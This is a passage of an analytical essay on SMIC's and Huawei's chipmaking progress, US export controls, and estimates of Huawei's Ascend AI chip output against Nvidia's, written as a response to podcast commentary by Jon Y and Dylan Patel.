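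Jon Y agreed that espionage could not be the whole explanation. He said East Germany and the Soviet Union ran their chip industries on a "conveyor belt of secrets" but could never mass produce what they copied, whereas China can. He attributed the difference to Huawei's "9-9-6" schedule (nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week) and to "struggle", a word he hears a lot about Huawei and traces to the Communist Party. As he tells it, Huawei's people expect to be fighting the United States within five years and work as if China depended on them.

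The Soviet comparison is a good argument against espionage as a full explanation, but a much weaker one for "struggle". SMIC bought its machines from the same suppliers as TSMC and hired TSMC's engineers, and the Soviet bloc could do neither. That alone might explain why China can mass-produce chips. Long hours are also common in Chinese technology companies, including the ones that fail. And Huawei's culture can't directly explain what happens inside SMIC, the separate company that makes the chips.

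Huawei reported spending 179.7 billion yuan (about $25 billion) on research and development in 2024. Hutcheson (2025) calculates in *Huawei announces 5nm* that half of that equals the combined research budgets of ASML and four other leading chip-equipment makers. Few companies have that much to spend, though a culture of struggle may help Huawei spend it well.

Jon Y's doubts about espionage are also better supported for Huawei's designs than for SMIC's process. The Kirin 9000S used processor cores that Huawei had designed itself, and Dylan Patel said that Huawei's Ascend AI chip looked nothing like its American counterparts. But SMIC's first 7 nm process looked a lot like TSMC's. Some of that resemblance could have come from Liang Mong-song and the other engineers who had worked at TSMC, rather than from stolen files.

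Jon Y also expressed caution about mainland sources on the podcast. Discussing a rumour about water in Chinese rockets, he said, "Nobody knows, even Chinese people don't know what's going on in China." The same caution applies to SMIC. A laboratory can measure the wires on a chip to the nanometre, but Abt admitted that it can't determine which machines made them. A finished phone contains only working dies, so examining one doesn't reveal how many others failed.

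### Past 7 nm

SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that SMIC probably couldn't develop anything beyond 7 nm without EUV, and Jon Y took the same view in his video on Liang. The Motte poster had dismissed the mining chip as the "swan song of Chinese industry", but recanted when the phone came out. Harjani (2023) wrote in *China's Chip Industry* that the phone drew attention to China's remaining bottlenecks as much as to the limits of American controls. James, however, thought SMIC could use multi-patterning to reach 5 nm and potentially 3 nm, and that a government set on self-sufficiency could ignore the losses.

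For two years the sceptics seemed to be right. HiSilicon's next phone chips, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, were still made on N+2. In June 2025 Hutcheson wrote that Huawei had reached 5 nm slightly earlier than he had forecast, and that at this rate it would catch up with the West by 2031. That month his employer, TechInsights, examined Huawei's new laptop chip, which was rumoured to be a 5 nm chip, and found that it was also made on N+2.

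TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process in the Kirin 9030 chip used in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, which came out in late 2025, and classed it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology. A week later, the firm's *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described its performance as approaching 5 nm-class.

Ahmad and Wagner compared N+3 with TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process that uses some EUV. SMIC's version is slightly denser, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre against 108 million. But its lowest wires are only 32.5 nm apart, too close for double patterning, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning there. TSMC's are about 40 nm apart. The chip also uses a lot of power for its performance. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws one watt and is 20% faster on integer arithmetic.

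Ahmad and Wagner's headline comparison was that N+3 has tighter wire spacing than Intel's newest process. They called the comparison cherry-picked themselves, but it annoyed TechInsights, which replied in *Can't forecast?* that SMIC was now six years behind, up from four in 2023. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis have become rivals, and Ahmad and Wagner's report doubles as an advertisement for SemiAnalysis' new teardown laboratory. The two firms' findings are still compatible, because SMIC is making denser chips than it did in 2023 but TSMC has advanced faster.

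Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible next process for SMIC, N+4, with about the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, which TSMC has had in production since 2020. They think each change it needs is feasible, but that making them all would be harder than the move to N+3. They also report that the government has made SMIC license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, so SMIC is no longer the only company with the knowledge.

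### LogicFolding

Huawei is also trying to make chips faster without shrinking the transistors. In May 2026 its executive He Tingbo presented what the company calls the tau scaling law. Tau stands for the time a system spends moving and processing data, and Huawei proposes to judge progress by how far that time falls. Its main method is LogicFolding, in which HiSilicon divides a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face. A signal can then cross to the other die instead of travelling along a wire to a distant part of the same die.

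Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, called LogicFolding a new name for advanced packaging. He said that people had been proposing stacked logic for five decades with little success because of cost and heat, and wondered whether Chinese design software could handle it. Ahmad and Wagner think more of it is new. AMD already sells processors with extra memory stacked on them, but Huawei's scheme splits a single block of logic across both dies. They mention a prototype design tool from Peking University, though it is far from replacing the American software Huawei can't buy.

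Asianometry does not accept Huawei's density figures as a sign of catching up. Huawei counts all the transistors above a given patch of the package, so stacking a second die raises the number even if neither die has improved. Its target for 2031 is 295 million transistors per square millimetre. Counted the same way, an AMD chip planned for 2026 would have 460 million.

The first LogicFolding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in a folding phone in September 2026. Huawei had kept quiet about the Mate 60 Pro's processor, but TechNode (2026) reported that it presented this one at a flagship launch, something it had not done with a processor in six years. According to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, Huawei claims that the design adds 55% to transistor density and 41% to power efficiency without a better process. If the two dies are the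 same size, a 55% density gain is small for a design that uses twice the silicon.

The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the upper die appears to be N+3 and does most of the computing, while the lower one appears to be the older N+2 and holds the cache memory and the input and output circuits. That is closer to AMD's stacked memory than Huawei's description suggests, which supports Hutcheson. But the connections are much denser than AMD's, and each major block does span both dies. Qualcomm apparently sees some value in the idea, since it will license the patents, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Downing's (2026) *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*.

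Stacking also uses more wafers, which SMIC is short of. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said before the Mate 90 launch on 1 October that China's advanced chip capacity was still "very limited" and that phones had to share it with the Ascend AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). Only the most expensive of the three main Mate 90 models has the Kirin 9050 Pro, according to Chu's *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The cheapest uses the previous year's Kirin 9030.

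## Export controls and China's supply of AI chips

The United States worries more about Huawei's Ascend chips, which Chinese companies use to train and run AI models, than about its phones. American controls began with Huawei alone and have since spread to chipmaking machines, AI chips, the memory used in those chips, and computers that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Two legal tools recur in the rules below. The Entity List names organisations that can receive covered goods only under a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

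| Date | Measure | What it restricted or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | US puts Huawei on the Entity List | American goods for Huawei |
| 2020 | US widens the foreign direct product rule | Chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American technology |
| December 2020 | US puts SMIC on the Entity List | American goods for SMIC, above all for 10 nm and below |
| October 2022 | First US rules for all of China | Fast AI chips, and machines for making 14/16 nm logic chips or better |
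| July 2023 | Japanese licence rules | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Dutch licence rules | ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines |
| October 2023 | US update | AI chips that Nvidia had slowed down to pass the 2022 test |
| December 2024 | US update | Advanced memory for AI chips, and foreign machines for certain fabs |
| April 2025 | US stops sales of Nvidia's H20 | Nvidia's main chip for China, until the US relented that summer |
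| June 2025 | Taiwan lists Huawei and SMIC | Taiwanese goods for either company |
| January 2026 | US opens the way for Nvidia's H200 | Sales of a much faster chip, case by case |
| November 2026 | US rule on overseas data centres | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The 2022 rules defined a banned AI chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a mistake because a manufacturer could state a lower speed or sell a chip whose speed the buyer could change later. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and went on selling them to China. The October 2023 update stopped that, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has far less computing power than an H100 but more memory.

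Chinese firms could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for another year. AI processors need these stacks of memory chips beside them to supply data fast enough. Chinese firms bought huge amounts of HBM until the December 2024 update, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The same update applied a stricter foreign direct product rule to sixteen organisations, including SMIC subsidiaries and fabs connected to Huawei, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

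The Trump administration then reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China after Nvidia's chief executive lobbied the president, according to City Journal. The commerce secretary also tied the reversal to China's supply of rare earths. Trump refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a smaller version of its newest chip, but later allowed sales of the H200. The H200's computing power is almost ten times the export-control threshold, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

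Chinese firms could also rent chips that they couldn't import. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, used Nvidia's best chips through Oracle and Google, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule to restrict this in November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, whereas leading American labs were training on 100,000 in 2024. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because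 chips might leak to China through those countries.

### "Success means they stop"

On his podcast in October 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Jon Y whether he agreed with Dylan Patel that the controls were a failure. Jon Y said that depended on their aim. He argued that lithography is not quite as crucial as people believe, because if a government keeps restricting one technology, others develop to make up for it. He added that the Chinese state had long believed in chipmaking, and "now they really believe it". He concluded that stopping the industry from progressing was "basically impossible".

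SMIC has since gone beyond 7 nm without EUV, which supports Jon Y on that narrow point. But "it will progress" doesn't specify how fast, and by the end he seems to have dropped his opening question about the aim of the controls. When the host suggested that SMIC's poor yields already meant the controls had succeeded, he answered, "Success means they stop. They're not stopping."

Supporters of the controls mostly want to keep China behind in AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI and only secondarily about semiconductors. American Compass' *Trump's Reversal on AI Chips Is a Historic Blunder* says the objective is the largest possible lead over China in total AI computing power. By that standard, the policy can be working even if China's chips improve every year, as long as the gap in computing power stays wide.

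Jon Y's test is less of a straw man when applied to the early rules, because the Biden administration said it wanted to limit China's ability to make the most advanced chips. After the Mate 60 Pro came out, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) said in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were failing to do this. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* took a similar view of chipmaking, but said the 2023 update had closed the main loopholes for AI chips.

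The host's reply was also hasty. Dylan Patel pointed out that SMIC's process was brand new and that TSMC and Intel had also started 7 nm without EUV. Low yields in the first year or two therefore didn't prove much about the controls.

There is better evidence now than when the host made his argument. Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, had two computing dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, thinks the likely reason is yield, since many of the older dies came from TSMC and Huawei now depends much more on SMIC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* noted that, on Huawei's roadmap, its 2026 chip would be less powerful than the one before it. If Huawei is shrinking its best AI chip to suit its foundry, that supports the host's argument.

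### Dylan Patel on chips, machines and jigsaw pieces

Dylan Patel thought the United States controlled sales of chips quite effectively, but sales of chipmaking machines less effectively. Smugglers could move only small quantities of chips, and the legal ones were slow enough. But in recent quarters China had accounted for about 48% of ASML's revenue and 45% of that of Applied Materials, the big American equipment maker. He said the result was backwards because China could use the machines it bought to build better chips than Nvidia could legally sell it.

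Patel blamed this partly on the government's decision to restrict particular SMIC sites instead of the whole company. He said that the Shanghai fab had 45 to 50 high-end immersion machines, and that SMIC was importing dozens more tools into Beijing, officially for 28 nm, while preparing to make 5 nm chips there. He named no source for the Beijing plans, but they are technically plausible. Doug O'Laughlin observed in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* that many machines for older chips also work for newer ones, so it is hard to write a rule that separates them.

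Patel compared chip manufacturing to a jigsaw puzzle. Every year or so Washington took away another piece or two, so China knew what to make next. He thought Washington should either take a bat to the table or leave the puzzle alone. The officials deciding what to restrict also had to ask ASML where to set the limit, and Jon Y suspected that ASML would consider which answer would cost it the most money.

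Later evidence supports part of this. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often match American equipment rules six months late or not at all, so Chinese companies can order years' worth of machines in the meantime. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 rule. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest customer.

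These cases show that slow, predictable rules encourage stockpiling. They are weaker evidence that China soon replaces whatever it loses. SiCarrier, a toolmaker Huawei set up to copy foreign machines, has raised $2.8 billion. But some machines are much harder to make than others, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

SemiAnalysis has also changed its verdict. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024), it called the controls effective but said they needed updates and stronger enforcement. The 2025 report goes further and says they have constrained Chinese chip production.

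### Would pooling the chips help?

On the podcast, Dylan Patel said China could make up for having fewer chips by concentrating them. It was still importing more than a million Nvidia chips a year, mostly H20s, but they were spread across many companies, and the best Chinese models seemed to come from a firm with 10,000 to 16,000. If President Xi put every chip in one place, Patel said, China could match any single American lab by 2026. He did not think electricity would be an obstacle, since China is constantly building power plants and substations.

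Jon Y had doubts about a centralised project. One that big would attract attention, and someone might infect it with a worm that made processors fail during a training run. The state might also put "an idiot bureaucrat at the top", who would spend his time on politics and become a single point of failure. Patel wasn't sure sabotage would be that simple, but he accepted that centralising could slow research because fewer people would get to try their own ideas. He also worried about how it would affect a company like DeepSeek, which was doing well without obvious government direction.

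Jon Y's worry about bureaucrats seems the stronger of his two objections, and DeepSeek's later experience supports it a little. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia after engineers sent by Huawei couldn't get a run to finish. A national pool would have to combine Nvidia and Ascend chips, which use different software.

Pooling would also achieve less now than Patel expected. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI computing power at about nine to one. At that ratio, any American lab with more than a ninth of the US total has more than all of China.

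### From wafers to Ascends

Dylan Patel estimated that SMIC had capacity for 25,000 to 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and got 50 to 80 good AI chip dies from each. That works out to 15 to 34 million dies a year. Huawei's actual output was far lower. Patel and colleagues later estimated it at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Of the 2025 chips, 653,000 were 910Cs, which use two dies each, so the year's output needed only about 1.5 million dies.

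Few of those dies had to come from SMIC. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the controls. The Ascend chips it shipped in 2024 and 2025 used about 2 million dies in total, so TSMC's dies alone could have covered both years, ignoring any that failed in packaging.

Several things explain the difference between what Patel's figures imply and what Huawei shipped:

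- **Yield.** Only about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres fit on a wafer. Patel's range therefore implies a yield of 62 to 100%, which doesn't fit his own remark that SMIC's yields were bad. At 30%, a wafer would give 24 good dies.
- **Phones.** SMIC gave most of its advanced wafers to other products, since small phone chips made more business sense.
- **Packaging.** A 910C needs two good dies and about eight stacks of HBM in one package, and a fault in assembly can waste all of them.
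- **Memory.** Huawei did not have enough HBM for the dies it could get.

With the yield corrected to 30%, the estimate is still 7 to 10 million dies a year, so most of the gap comes from SMIC's other customers and the shortage of memory. SMIC has also kept expanding. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and no longer considered that capacity the bottleneck for Ascends.

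### The memory shortage

China had collected about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, mostly from Samsung, which is enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile to run out around the end of 2025. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends. They thought Huawei could have made over 5 million if it had plenty of memory. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but had not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

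Huawei has done better than that forecast. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends. About 240,000 of them use Chinese HBM, close to what SemiAnalysis had predicted, and roughly another half a million use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The other 750,000 are a version of the Ascend 950 that doesn't use HBM. It appears to use cheaper, slower memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities.

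This is a good example of Jon Y's argument about pulling threads, though it involves memory and not lithography. Huawei was deprived of one component, so it designed a chip around another. But the new chip moves data at half the speed of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for reading users' prompts, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answers does.

### Huawei against Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei, and each is much faster. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. The upper end of Epoch's range is 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, also puts the 2026 figure at 4%, down from 5% in 2025 and falling to 2% in 2027. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026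 cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, 1 to 2% of American output. All of these estimates use the chips' rated performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

People who think the controls have backfired look at the Chinese market, where Nvidia's share of AI chips for data centres fell to 34% in the first half of 2026 while Huawei's reached 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which cites the research firm IDC. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's summary of the same data, gives 678,000 chips for Nvidia, down 44% in a year, and 572,000 for Huawei, up 86%. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Huawei, which Trump had tried to cripple in his first term, is now central to China's AI effort.

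The worry is that the controls have given Huawei customers it could not have won from Nvidia. As those customers find faults in its software and Huawei fixes them, its next chip could become easier to sell. Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously but says the process has barely begun. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia for their most demanding work. Nvidia's losses came partly from American rules and partly from Beijing, which had been pressing its technology companies not to buy the H20.

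Both sets of figures can be right. IDC counts chips sold in China, and Huawei can win a large share of that market while producing very little by Nvidia's standards. China is also less far behind in total computing power than Huawei's output suggests. Parrack puts that gap at nine to one, and Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Both are much smaller than the 25-to-one gap between Nvidia and Huawei, partly because China also has other chipmakers and many Nvidia chips. Decisions about H200 sales and rented computers therefore matter more for the next few years than anything SMIC is likely to do. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group says Washington will most likely end up somewhere between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly.

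Chinese memory production is growing quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get domestically in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from about 3 times to 9 times, so with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, it would make 12 to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Epoch's summary of the research, forecasts that Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030. Jon Y was right that lithography wasn't the linchpin in 2025 and 2026, when Huawei mainly lacked memory. It may become one later in the decade, once Huawei has enough memory but SMIC still can't match the density of TSMC's chips.
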